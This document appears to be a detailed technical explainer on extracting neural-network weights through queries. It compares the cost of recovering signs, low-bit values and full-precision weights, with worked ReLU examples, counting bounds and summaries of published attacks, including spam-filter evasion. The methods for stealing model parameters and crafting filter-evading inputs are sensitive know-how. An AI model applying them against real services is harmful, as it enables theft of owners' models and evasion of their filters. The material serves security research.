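# Extracting only the signs or a few bits of a neural network's weights through queries: what it saves and what it loses

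## What queries reveal about a network, and the two meanings of "sign"

Model extraction is the attempt to copy a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying the answers. Training a neural network sets a long list of numbers, mostly weights. Owners tend to keep these numbers private because training is expensive, but still let customers send queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for an attack. The attacker may want the model without paying for its training (theft), or may want a copy to practise on, for instance to design inputs that will fool the original (reconnaissance).

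One branch of this research uses methods from code-breaking to try to recover every weight to many decimal places. An attacker might settle for less, such as a rough value for each weight, or just whether it is positive or negative. Whether this saves enough work to justify the lost precision depends on what queries reveal and on what "sign" means, because researchers use the word for two different things.

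### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The usual rule in extraction research is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on, or active, when its total is positive and off when it is negative. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer.

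Here is a network with two inputs, x and y, one layer of two neurons, A and B, and one output, f:

A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1)
B = ReLU(2x − y)
f = 3A − 2B + 1

It has six weights (1, 3, 2, −1, 3, −2) and three biases (−1, 0, 1). For the input x = 2, y = 1, neuron A outputs 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and neuron B outputs 4 − 1 = 3, so f = 12 − 6 + 1 = 7. Suppose the network sits behind a service that answers "yes" when f is positive, as it is here, and "no" otherwise.

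Realistic targets repeat the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, worked on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and about 1.2 million weights. (Hidden layers are those before the output.)

### Flat pieces and creases

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output follows an ordinary linear formula. Two neurons with two states each make four formulas:

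- both off: f = 1
- only A on: f = 3x + 9y − 2
- only B on: f = −4x + 2y + 1
- both on: f = −x + 11y − 2

The graph of f above the x–y plane is a sheet made of four flat pieces that meet along two straight creases. One crease is the line x + 3y = 1, where A's total is zero, and the other is y = 2x, where B's total is zero. An input at which a neuron's total is zero is called a critical point of that neuron. Deeper networks have far more pieces, and the creases of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers, but every piece is still flat.

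An attacker who receives the value of f can find these creases. With y fixed at 1, the output stays at 1 as x increases to −2, rises with slope 3 until x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1. To locate the second bend, the attacker measures the slope on either side and extends the two lines, 3x + 7 and −x + 9, until they meet at x = 0.5. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe this procedure, along with a check that no other bend lies between the two measurement points.

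The critical point (0.5, 1) belongs to B, and an attacker can use it to recover B's weights up to a common factor. Where B is off, f changes by 3 per unit of x and 9 per unit of y; where B is on, it changes by −1 and 11. A contributes equally on both sides, so subtracting the first pair from the second removes A's contribution and leaves −4 and 2. These are B's weights, 2 and −1, each multiplied by −2, the weight connecting B to the output, which the attacker does not know. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cancel this factor by dividing one change by the other, which gives 2/(−4) = −1/2, the ratio of B's second weight to its first. A neuron's signature is its weights up to an unknown nonzero factor. The attacker can also find the bias on the same scale, because B's total is zero at (0.5, 1).

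If the network has more layers, the attacker recovers the first, removes its effect computationally, and moves on to the second. This layer is harder to recover because the attacker controls only the network's input and can no longer change the numbers entering the target layer one at a time. On average, about half of the earlier neurons are also off at any given critical point, so a single point reveals only part of a signature and the attacker has to combine several parts.

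### What no query can settle

Suppose we double everything that goes into A, so that it computes ReLU(2x + 6y − 2), and halve its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5. At (2, 1) neuron A now outputs 8 instead of 4, but its contribution is still 12 and f is still 7. In fact, f stays the same at every input, and any other positive factor would work as well as 2. Swapping A and B, along with their outgoing weights, also leaves f unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction of a ReLU network impossible, because queries can at best identify a family of networks that behave identically.

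Queries cannot detect changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a proof that, with one hidden layer, rescaling and reordering neurons are the only such changes unless two neurons share a crease. In deeper networks, whether there are others depends on the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer has a region of weight settings where rescaling and reordering are the only ones. In such a region, the function has as many independent degrees of freedom as there are parameters minus hidden neurons, which is 9 − 2 = 7 for the example. The paper also constructs regions where further changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, even though no neuron is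 superfluous.

For an attacker who wants a working copy, losing the positive factor costs nothing. A negative factor is another matter.

### One bit per neuron, or one bit per weight

Multiplying A's weights and bias by −1 makes it compute ReLU(−x − 3y + 1). Its signature and crease stay the same, but A is now on wherever it used to be off. At (2, 1) its total is −4, so it outputs 0, and f drops from 7 to −5. Negating the outgoing weight as well would not restore the original value, because 0 times any weight is still 0. The signature therefore lacks one bit of information, the neuron sign, which specifies the side of the crease on which the neuron is active.

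The bend does not reveal this bit, because flipping A subtracts 3(x + 3y − 1) from f at every input, which tilts the whole sheet but leaves each crease just as sharp. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, use the general fact that the creases and the changes of slope across them determine such a function only up to one overall linear term. An attack therefore needs a separate step to find neuron signs, and that step used to be the slow one. The problem arises because ReLU is asymmetric. With tanh, an older activation rule that treats positive and negative totals symmetrically, negating both the incoming and the outgoing weights of a neuron does not change the network's function.

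Even for ReLU, the bit is occasionally meaningless. Layers after the first receive only the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative, so a neuron in these layers with no negative weight or bias never switches off. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that these always-on neurons can compensate for the tilt. Two networks with opposite neuron signs may then compute the same function, so no one could tell them apart by querying them.

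The other meaning of sign comes from research on compression. There one keeps the sign of every individual weight and throws away its size, at a cost of one bit per weight. Do this to the example and the six weights become 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 (the biases are already −1, 0 and 1):

A = ReLU(x + y − 1)
B = ReLU(x − y)
f = A − B + 1

At (2, 1) this gives f = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which is the wrong number but still gives the right answer, "yes". At (10, 1), the original has A = 12 and B = 19, so f = 36 − 38 + 1 = −1 and the answer is "no". The signs-only version has A = 10 and B = 9, so f is 2 again and it wrongly answers "yes". Keeping only the signs also moves A's crease from x + 3y = 1 to x + y = 1, whereas flipping a neuron sign never moves that neuron's crease.

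Low-bit weights fall between signs and full precision. Each is stored or known to only a few bits, typically one to eight. Two bits allow four values, and if those are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the example's two weights of 3 shrink to 2 and the other four stay the same.

| Version of the example | f at (2, 1) | f at (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| Neuron sign of A flipped | −5 (no) | −37 (no) |
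| Weight signs only | 2 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
| Two bits per weight | 1 (yes) | −15 (no) |

We can't infer anything about trained networks from these figures. Large networks can compensate for low-precision weights, and keeping only the signs can preserve much of their behaviour.

There are also far fewer neuron signs than weight signs. The classifier of Canales-Martínez and colleagues has 8 × 256 = 2,048 neuron signs and about 1.2 million weight signs. A neuron's sign determines the signs of its weights only once its signature is known. If an attacker knows that B's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, one more bit settles both of their signs, and the same would be true of a neuron with 3,072 inputs. So an attack that recovers signatures and neuron signs also recovers the hidden layers' weight signs, but only after measuring the weights' relative sizes. The 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues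 works this way, as do the improvements that Canales-Martínez and colleagues made to it. Neither is designed to learn the weight signs while leaving the sizes unknown.

### What the attacker sees

The attacker in the walk along y = 1 read off the exact value of f. Many services return less. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, list five levels of access:

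- S1: the name of the most likely class
- S2: that name with its probability
- S3: the few most likely classes with their probabilities
- S4: all classes with their probabilities
- S5: the raw output numbers, called logits, before the model turns them into probabilities

S5 is numerical-output access and S1 is label-only access. Work on S5 usually makes other generous assumptions, which *Navigating the Deep* (2025) states: the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and receives complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

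A label carries far less information, at most log₂ K bits for K classes, which is one bit for a yes/no service and about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) caution in *Extraction meets Distillation* that this limit applies to a single answer and does not by itself determine how many answers an attack needs. Labels also leave more undetermined, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no label.

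A label-only attacker detects neither crease on the walk along y = 1, because the answer stays "yes" past both and changes only at x = 9, where f passes through zero. But the border between "yes" and "no" is made of straight pieces, and it can bend only where it crosses a crease. In the example, it bends at x = 5/14, y = 3/14, where A's total and f are both zero. An input like this is called a dual point, and label-only attacks look for dual points by following the border until it turns.

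Neuron B has no dual point. On its crease B outputs 0, so f = 3A + 1, which is never below 1, and the border cannot reach the crease. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limitation in their 2024 paper: their attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not help shape the border.

### What counts as success

Jagielski and colleagues rank the attacker's goals from hardest to easiest. In functionally equivalent extraction, the copy must give the same output as the original on every input. In fidelity extraction, it must make the same predictions as the original, including the mistakes, on a chosen set of inputs. In task-accuracy extraction, it only has to do the task as well as the original, so correcting the original's mistakes raises its accuracy but lowers its fidelity.

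In practice researchers relax the first goal. Carlini and colleagues accept a copy whose output lies within a small error ε of the original's on all but a small share δ of inputs. The common measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original predict the same class. Agreement can be perfect even when the copy's weights are wrong. The two-bit version in the table agrees with the original on both test inputs, although two of its weights are wrong. Agreement also depends on which test inputs are used. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) measures it on 100,000 random inputs, while another team might use real photographs.

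### Assisted and black-box experiments

In a black-box experiment, the attack uses only information from queries. In an assisted experiment, the researchers also let it read some quantities directly from inside the network. In either case, it is fair to score the finished copy by checking it against the true weights.

Biswas and colleagues are unusually open about the help their code receives. It reads exact slopes, the on-off states of hidden neurons, and the true weights of earlier layers. In one variant, it also compares each candidate signature with the true one before accepting it, which no real attacker could do. Other papers assume that part of the extraction is already done. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for finding neuron signs, taking as given all the earlier layers and the signatures of the current one. For one of its two networks, it also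 computes the border's directions from the weights and only estimates how many queries that would have taken. For the other, it reports the number of queries actually made.

This kind of help can hide the hardest part of an attack. The 2024 method of Carlini and colleagues finds a neuron's sign by walking along the border between classes and measuring the distance to a bend that a later layer causes. Ito and colleagues point out that in the tests on trained networks, the program calculated the border's directions from the weights and detected every switching neuron from internal states, without error. A real attacker would have to use queries for each of those measurements and would get noisy answers. An error in an early layer also carries over into every layer recovered after it. A black-box run can be unrealistic too. Carlini and colleagues later added one to their paper, but Ito and colleagues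 note that its target was a specially constructed network whose weights were not learned from data.

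## Counting arguments and proofs: how many queries a sign or a bit must cost

The answers an attack collects must contain enough information to identify the right weights. This sets a minimum number of queries for every method, and the minimum is much lower for signs than for full weights. However, an attack may need more queries than the minimum. When the attacker sees exact outputs and the weights can be any numbers, recovering only the signs saves very few queries.

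### The counting bound

Suppose the unknown model is one of M candidates and each query returns one of A possible answers. After T queries there are at most A × A × … × A = A^T possible sequences of answers. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers does not add any, because each sequence so far leads to just one next query, which again has A answers. If there are more candidates than sequences, at least two candidates give the same sequence and the attacker cannot tell them apart. So A^T must be at least M, or, taking logarithms,

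T × log₂ A ≥ log₂ M.

The number of queries times the number of bits per answer must be at least the number of unknown bits. An answer with A possible values carries at most log₂ A bits, which is 1 for yes/no labels, log₂ K for K classes, and at most 64 for 64-bit outputs.

These are maximum values, which an answer reaches only if all its possible values are equally likely. Entropy, the average information in an uncertain outcome, covers the other cases. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (Galvin, 2014) uses it to derive bounds of this kind. A yes/no answer has an entropy of one bit if "yes" comes up half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it comes up 99 times in 100. An attacker whose answers are that lopsided needs at least twelve times as many queries. Entropy also accounts for prior knowledge about the weights. If 60% of the weights were positive, each sign would still hold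 0.97 bits. The signs of trained weights look nearly random, so guessing saves little.

### A network with 100,480 weights

Take a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output. It has 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480 weights. Leaving out the biases, the bound gives these minimum numbers of queries:

| What the attacker wants | Unknown bits | One-bit labels | 64-bit outputs |
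|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of every weight | 100,480 | 100,480 | 1,570 |
| Every weight to 32 bits | 3,215,360 | 3,215,360 | 50,240 |

The attacker needs slightly less than this, since no query can reveal the order of the neurons or their scales. The 128 neurons have 128! possible orders, so their order accounts for about 716 bits, and the scales account for one 32-bit number per neuron. Subtracting these changes every figure by less than 1%.

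The table gives only lower bounds on the number of queries. Fewer than 1,570 queries cannot reveal all the signs, but even 1,570 may not be enough. The bound for signs is 1/32 of the bound for 32-bit weights, but the actual saving could be different.

In practice, attacks need many more queries. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a network of this shape with about 2^21.5 (2.97 million) queries, which is about 30 per weight and 59 times the bound for 32-bit weights. The largest error in any weight was 2^−29.4, so the attack recovered roughly one correct binary place per query, although each answer was a 64-bit number.

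Part of the gap comes from the subtraction that isolates a weight. Every output combines the contributions of all the active neurons, so the attacker separates one neuron's contribution by comparing outputs at inputs very close together. Those outputs are nearly equal, so their leading digits cancel. According to Carlini and colleagues, this leaves the first layer's weights accurate to about 20 bits. Each measurement also takes several queries, because the attacker needs the slope on both sides of a crease.

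Random searching also wastes queries, because the attack finds critical points along random lines and cannot control which neuron each point belongs to. If every neuron were equally likely each time, the attack would need to find 695 critical points on average to hit all 128 neurons at least once, more than five per neuron.

Greater accuracy takes more queries. After a first estimate, Carlini and colleagues refine each neuron by locating new critical points for it, about one per weight, and solving for the weights again. They keep each search so narrow that about half of them fail, because a wider search would too often find the wrong neuron. If a search takes five queries, this step uses around ten queries per weight. It reduces the relative error from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. An attacker who wanted only the signs in a network with one hidden layer could skip it, since an error of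 2^−15 is already small enough to determine the sign of any weight that isn't tiny.

The bound can be too low by far more than a factor of 59. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network whose output is zero everywhere except inside one small box. For each of k inputs, three ReLUs produce a bump that is zero outside a narrow interval. A final ReLU adds up the bumps and subtracts k − 1, so its output is positive only where all the bumps are near their peaks. With three inputs and 256 possible values for each, there are 256³ ≈ 16.8 million possible boxes. Identifying one takes only 24 bits, so according to the bound, a single query with a 64-bit answer could be enough. But a query that misses the box returns zero and rules out only the box it tested, so the attacker may need millions of queries. Nobody would train a network like this, but it shows that the bound doesn't guarantee a procedure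 that needs so few queries.

### Exact outputs: the sign costs as much as the number

A model with no hidden layer computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Setting all the inputs to zero returns b. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to zero returns that input's weight plus b, and subtracting b leaves the weight, with its sign and all its digits. So d + 1 queries recover the whole model, or 785 queries for 784 inputs.

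An attacker who wants only the signs still needs all 785 queries if the weights can be any real numbers, even though the counting bound is only 13 (784 bits fit into 13 answers of 64 bits). The model has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact answer gives one linear equation in them. With only d equations, there is at least one way to change the weights and bias together that leaves every answer the same. A large enough change of this kind, in one direction or the other, reverses the sign of at least one weight. For example, if b is known to be 0 and the input (1, 1) returns 1, the weights could be 2 and −1, or −1 and 2, or 0.5 and 0.5.

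So in this case, extracting only the signs saves no queries. The answers contain plenty of bits, but the attacker cannot get the bits about the signs without also getting those about the sizes.

The search for a crease in a network with a hidden layer is similar. Bisection repeatedly halves an interval and keeps the half where the slope changes. It takes about p queries to find p bits of the crease's position, because it uses each answer only to choose a half. Jagielski and colleagues instead measure the slopes on both sides and calculate where the two lines meet. This takes four queries for the slopes and a fifth to check that there is only one bend between them. The result is accurate to more than 20 bits, and settling for a rougher position would save hardly any queries.

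Their attack on networks with one hidden layer is also unusual in treating the size of a weight, its sign and the neuron sign as three separate problems. The network from the first section has A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1), B = ReLU(2x − y) and f = 3A − 2B + 1, and B has a critical point at (0.5, 1). As x increases through this point, the slope of f changes from 3 to −1, a change of −4. As y increases through it, the slope changes from 11 to 9, a change of −2. Both changes are negative even though B's weights, 2 and −1, have opposite signs. Increasing x switches B on and increasing y switches it off, but the graph bends downward in both cases because B enters f with a weight of −2. The measurements therefore give the ratio of the two weights' sizes, 4 to 2, but not their signs.

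To find the signs, the attack moves along both inputs at once and measures how much the slope changes. The change would be 6 if the two weights had the same sign, because their effects add, and 2 if they had opposite signs, because their effects partly cancel. In the example, the slope goes from 12 to 10, so the signs are opposite. Comparing every weight with the first one in this way determines all the signs within a neuron relative to each other, so only one bit, the neuron sign, remains unknown.

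That last bit takes three queries. The attacker queries an input where every hidden neuron's total is zero, then one point forward and one point backward along a direction that changes only one neuron's total. In the example, both totals are zero at (1/7, 2/7), where f = 1. A step of (1/7, 2/7) raises A's total to 1 and leaves B's at zero. f is 4 at the forward point and still 1 at the backward point, so A is active on the forward side. The attacker can work out these points from the signatures and biases already recovered, provided the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

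For d inputs and h hidden neurons, Jagielski and colleagues give the following query counts, in which "order of" hides a constant factor:

| Step | Queries |
|---|---|
| Find a critical point of every neuron | order of h log h |
| Sizes of the weights | order of d per neuron |
| Weight signs, relative to each other | order of d per neuron |
| Neuron signs | 3 per neuron |
| Output layer | h, or none if earlier queries are reused |

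The two steps that take d queries per neuron account for most of the queries. Finding the relative signs takes about as many queries as finding the sizes. It also relies on the sizes, because the attacker has to know whether the combined change equals the sum or the difference of the separate ones, so this attack can't skip them. Carlini and colleagues describe an idealized variant that keeps the neuron on one known side while measuring. Each measurement then gives a signed ratio, which contains both size and sign, so there is no separate size step to skip. Skipping the neuron signs would save almost nothing. They take 384 queries for 128 neurons, while Jagielski and colleagues' full attack on a network of about 100,000 weights made about 1.2 million.

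That attack used about 12 queries per weight at every network size tested, which fits the predicted growth with d × h. It recovered the first layer to an average of 23 bits. However, roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and in the comparison that Carlini and colleagues published for the 784-128-1 network, its largest weight error was about 0.29. Their own attack used two and a half times as many queries and had a largest error of 2^−29.4. The attack with fewer queries had already recovered most of the digits, and the additional queries mainly made them reliable for every weight.

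Jagielski and colleagues argue that any attack needs at least on the order of d × h queries, since the network has that many parameters. They count unknown numbers rather than unknown bits, so their argument no longer applies when the attacker already knows that each weight takes one of only a few values. In that case, one answer can determine many weights.

### Labels only: one query per bit

An attacker who sees only labels cannot use the trick of intersecting two lines, so the natural method is bisection. Suppose the answer changes from "no" to "yes" somewhere between 0 and 1. A query at 0.5 shows which half contains the change, the next query narrows it to a quarter, and p queries locate it to within 2^−p. Since a yes/no label holds at most one bit, no method can improve on this in general. Each further bit of each weight takes about one more query.

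In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek turned this into a procedure, with a proof, for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "yes" when the total exceeds a threshold. Their example was a spam filter, with "yes" meaning spam. The attacker starts with one input of each class and changes the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second. At some point the label must flip. The inputs just before and after the flip differ in only one feature, so the flip shows whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, and finding the first one takes at most as many queries as there are features.

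The attacker then measures every other weight against the first. The overall scale of a linear classifier doesn't affect its labels, so the attacker can treat the first weight as 1 or −1. The attacker bisects along that feature to find an input almost exactly on the border, then moves the feature by one unit so that the total falls 1 below the threshold. From there the attacker changes one other feature until the label flips. If this takes an increase of 0.25, the weight is 1 / 0.25 = 4, and if it takes a decrease of 2, the weight is −0.5. The attacker takes larger and larger steps until the label changes and then bisects, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the two weights.

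Before starting this search, the procedure tries one very large step in each direction. If neither flips the label, it treats the weight as zero, and if one does, the direction of that step reveals the sign. An attacker who needs only the signs could stop there, after about two queries per weight, or 1,568 queries for 784 features. Recovering 20 further bits per weight would add about 15,680 queries. In this setting, the number of queries saved is roughly proportional to the number of bits left out.

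These searches require features that the attacker can adjust continuously. Many spam filters only register whether a word is present, and Lowd and Meek prove that with such on/off features even finding the signs can be intractable. For example, a filter might have four words with weights 3, 5, 8 and 11, a threshold of 16, and one more word with weight 0.5. Adding this last word changes the label only if the weights of the other words present add up to exactly 16, as 5 and 11 do. To find a sign witness for it, the attacker therefore has to find a subset of the numbers with a given sum. That is easy for four numbers, but the general problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. The counting bound does not reflect this difficulty, because the missing sign is still only one bit.

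The attacker may not need that bit. A feature's sign is irrelevant if no combination of words makes the feature matter, and a spammer only wants a message that gets through with few changes. For on/off features that are all equally hard to change, Lowd and Meek give a method that doesn't try to learn the signs. It starts from a legitimate message, treated as the spam message plus a list of changes. It then removes changes one by one, or replaces two with one, as long as the message still passes the filter. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

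They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker knew only a list of words, either 23,000 from a dictionary or one of two lists of 1,000. In successful runs, the attack made between 11% and 17% more changes than the minimum to the median message, and 50% more in the worst case. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, but the worst run took almost 6.5 million. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a first word that changed the label. These results come from linear filters, and a network with hidden layers has no single sign per input feature. But they show that an attacker can sometimes get a message past a filter without recovering the signs of its weights.

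### Noisy outputs: four times the queries per bit

If a service adds fresh random noise to each answer, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. The typical error of an average of n answers is √n times smaller than that of a single answer. Each additional bit of precision halves the error, so it requires four times as many queries.

Suppose each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker wants the sign of a weight of 0.05 in a linear model. Raising the corresponding input by one unit changes the output by 0.05, but the noise would usually hide this change in a single pair of answers. Sending each of the two queries 32 times, 64 queries in total, and averaging the answers reduces the typical error of the difference to 0.025, half the weight. The attacker then gets the sign right about 98% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. Learning ten more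 bits of the weight would multiply the number of queries by 4^10, to about 67 million.

| What the attacker sees (linear model) | Queries for one sign | Queries for ten more bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | 2 | none |
| Labels only, starting near the border | about 2 | about 10 |
| Outputs with noise, as in the example | 64 | about 67 million |

Noise gives the attacker the strongest reason to stop early, but the number of queries needed to learn a sign depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.005 would need a hundred times as many queries as one of 0.05 to reach the same confidence, so an attacker with a limited number of queries learns the signs of the large weights first and may never learn those of the smallest. A larger step in the input helps because it changes the output more, but in a ReLU network the step must not cross a point where a neuron switches on or off. Averaging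 repeated queries doesn't help against plain rounding, because the same query returns the same rounded number every time.

### When the attacker knows that the weights are coarse

If the weights can take only a few values and the attacker knows which, a single query that returns an exact output can reveal every weight. For example, suppose a linear model has no bias and its weights are all 0 or 1, and the attacker sets the inputs to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the weights are 1, 0, 1, 1, the output is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. No other set of weights gives 13, because every whole number has only one binary form.

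The output has to be long enough to hold all the weights read in one query. A standard 64-bit floating-point number represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2^53, so one answer can hold 53 one-bit weights, and 784 weights take 15 queries. The general method needs hundreds. Four-bit weights work the same way with inputs of 1, 16, 256 and so on. Each answer then holds 13 weights, so 784 weights take 61 queries. Here the number of queries grows almost in proportion to the bits per weight, as the counting bound would suggest.

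If the service accepts only inputs of 0 or 1, the attacker can no longer use powers of two. Each query selects some of the weights and returns how many of them are 1. This is the coin-weighing problem. Some of n coins are counterfeit and lighter than the rest by a known amount, and weighing a group on an accurate scale shows how many counterfeits it contains. The task is to identify all the counterfeits in as few weighings as possible, with every group chosen in advance.

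Three weighings are enough to find the counterfeits among four coins if each weighing gives the number of counterfeits on the scale. Coins 1 and 2 are weighed together, then 1 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4. With a counterfeit written as 1 and a genuine coin as 0, subtracting the first two counts from the third leaves coin 4 minus twice coin 1. This difference can be 0, 1, −2 or −1, and each value corresponds to one combination of coins 1 and 4. For example, if the coins are 1, 0, 1, 1, the counts are 1, 2 and 2, and the difference is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. Coins 1 and 4 are therefore both counterfeit, and the first two counts then show whether coins 2 and 3 are.

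For large n the minimum is about 2n / log₂ n weighings. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) credits the lower bound to Erdős and Rényi and the matching constructions to Lindström and, independently, to Cantor and Mills. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012), Erdős and Rényi's method needed about log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 times n / log₂ n weighings. The later constructions reduced that factor to 2, which matches the lower bound to leading order. For n = 784 the formula gives roughly 163 weighings, about a fifth of the number needed to test the coins one by one.

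The factor of 2 comes from the entropy of the counts. If each coin is counterfeit with probability one half, close to half the coins in a large group are nearly always counterfeit. The count therefore varies only over a range of about √n, which amounts to half of log₂ n bits. If each count, which can be anything from 0 to n, gave the full log₂ n bits, n / log₂ n weighings would be enough, so the attacker needs twice that many.

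This saving disappears when each answer is a single bit. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Parity Queries for Binary Classification*, studied queries that return only whether a selected group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Recovering k unknown bits takes at least on the order of k such queries, compared with k / log k when the answers are exact counts. They also found that an attacker who accepts errors in a small, shrinking share of the bits still needs at least on the order of k queries, although each query can then involve fewer of the unknown bits.

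All of this also applies to signs if every weight is known to be either +1 or −1, because adding the sum of the inputs to the output and halving the result gives exactly what a model with weights of 1 and 0 would return. It does not apply to the signs of ordinary weights. If counterfeit coins can differ from genuine ones by any unknown amount, and any number of coins may be counterfeit, then n − 1 weighings always leave some combination of changes that no reading would show, so the attacker needs n weighings for n coins. An attacker who wants only coarse information about precise weights therefore does not get the saving, which requires the weights themselves to be coarse and their possible values to be known.

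## Experiments with numerical outputs: how neuron signs became cheap

The three-query method for finding a neuron's sign requires changing one neuron's total without changing the others, which is rarely possible deeper in a network. In 2020, finding signs was therefore the slowest part of the best attack available, though it used very few queries. Within four years, better methods had eliminated most of that computing time, and recovering signatures proved to be the obstacle to attacking deeper layers.

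### The attack of 2020

Carlini and colleagues recover a network layer by layer, but their random search finds critical points without identifying which neuron, or even which layer, each belongs to. The attack therefore computes a signature at each point as if the point belonged to the current layer. Two points on the same neuron of that layer give matching signatures. Points from later layers should give signatures that match nothing, so the attack keeps only the signatures that recur.

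From the second layer on, the attack must combine several points to recover each signature. Suppose a neuron's five incoming weights are in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2 : 2 : 5. One critical point might give (2, 6, ?, 4, ?) and another (−1, −3, ?, ?, −5). The entries known at both points have the same ratio, so the points probably belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second set by −2 and merging the two gives (2, 6, ?, 4, 10). To find the missing entry, the attack follows the neuron's crease to an input where the third neuron of the previous layer is on.

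In these layers the attacker has to step in random directions, so each measurement mixes all the weights visible at that point. Solving the resulting equations gives the weights' sizes and signs together, up to the common factor.

Only the neuron signs are then missing. A layer of n neurons has 2^n possible combinations of signs, and in the general case the attack tries them all. To test a combination, it uses critical points of a single neuron in the next layer, which are inputs where that neuron's total is zero. If the signs are right, the attacker can calculate the current layer's output at each of these points, and one set of weights and a bias will give a total of zero at all of them. If any sign is wrong, almost certainly no such set exists.

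Collecting the points takes a number of queries proportional to n, and the tests require none. But every additional neuron doubles the number of tests. Ten neurons have 1,024 sign combinations, 20 have about a million, and 256 have about 10^77.

Carlini and colleagues could avoid the search in networks that narrow quickly. If each layer has about half as many neurons as the one before, the attacker can usually still change one total at a time. Their largest network with more than one hidden layer narrowed this way, from 80 inputs to hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. Extracting its 4,020 parameters took about 371,000 queries, or 92 per parameter. In networks that don't narrow, the search limited the attack to layers of at most a few tens of neurons.

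### One system of equations for a whole layer

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with polynomial-time methods, whose computing time grows like a fixed power of the layer's size instead of doubling with every neuron. Their system-of-equations method calculates how strongly each neuron affects the output near one chosen input. A neuron that is off there has no effect, so its value in the solution is zero.

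Take the two-neuron network from the first section, with A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1), B = ReLU(2x − y) and f = 3A − 2B + 1. Suppose an attacker has recovered A's total as x + 3y − 1, which is right, and B's as −2x + y, which has the wrong neuron sign. At the input (0, 1), f is 7. Raising x by 0.1 raises the attacker's total for A by 0.1, lowers the one for B by 0.2, and raises f by 0.3. Raising y by 0.1 instead raises the two totals by 0.3 and 0.1, and f by 0.9. If a and b stand for the effects of the two neurons on f, then

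0.1a − 0.2b = 0.3
0.3a + 0.1b = 0.9

The solution is a = 3 and b = 0, so A is on at (0, 1) and B is off. The attacker's total for A at this input is 2, which is positive, as it should be for a neuron that is on. The total for B is 1, also positive even though B is off, so the attacker flips B's sign.

Three queries determine the signs of both neurons, and n neurons take n + 1 queries. That is about one query per bit, far more than the counting bound requires, for the same reason as in the linear model. If the network has 3,072 inputs, 786,432 weights lead into a layer of 256 neurons, but finding the signs of those neurons takes only 257 queries.

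The method needs as many independent equations as there are neurons, so the attacker must be able to vary the layer's totals in that many independent ways. Neurons that are off in earlier layers reduce the number of ways available. In the image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, small changes to the 3,072 inputs produced on average only 127 independent changes after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second and 68 from the fourth onwards, too few for a layer of 256 neurons. The method usually works for the first two hidden layers, because the attacker can choose an input that turns on every neuron in the first. For it to work on later layers, each layer would have to be about half as wide as the one before.

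### Wiggling one neuron at a time

For most layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues use another method, the neuron wiggle. From a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker takes a small step that changes the neuron's total as much as possible, and then the same step in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change along on the side where it switches on and blocks it on the side where it stays off, so the output tends to change more on the active side.

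The best step is in the direction of the neuron's own weights. The attacker can find it without knowing the neuron's sign, because reversing all the weights only reverses the step, and the attacker tries both directions anyway.

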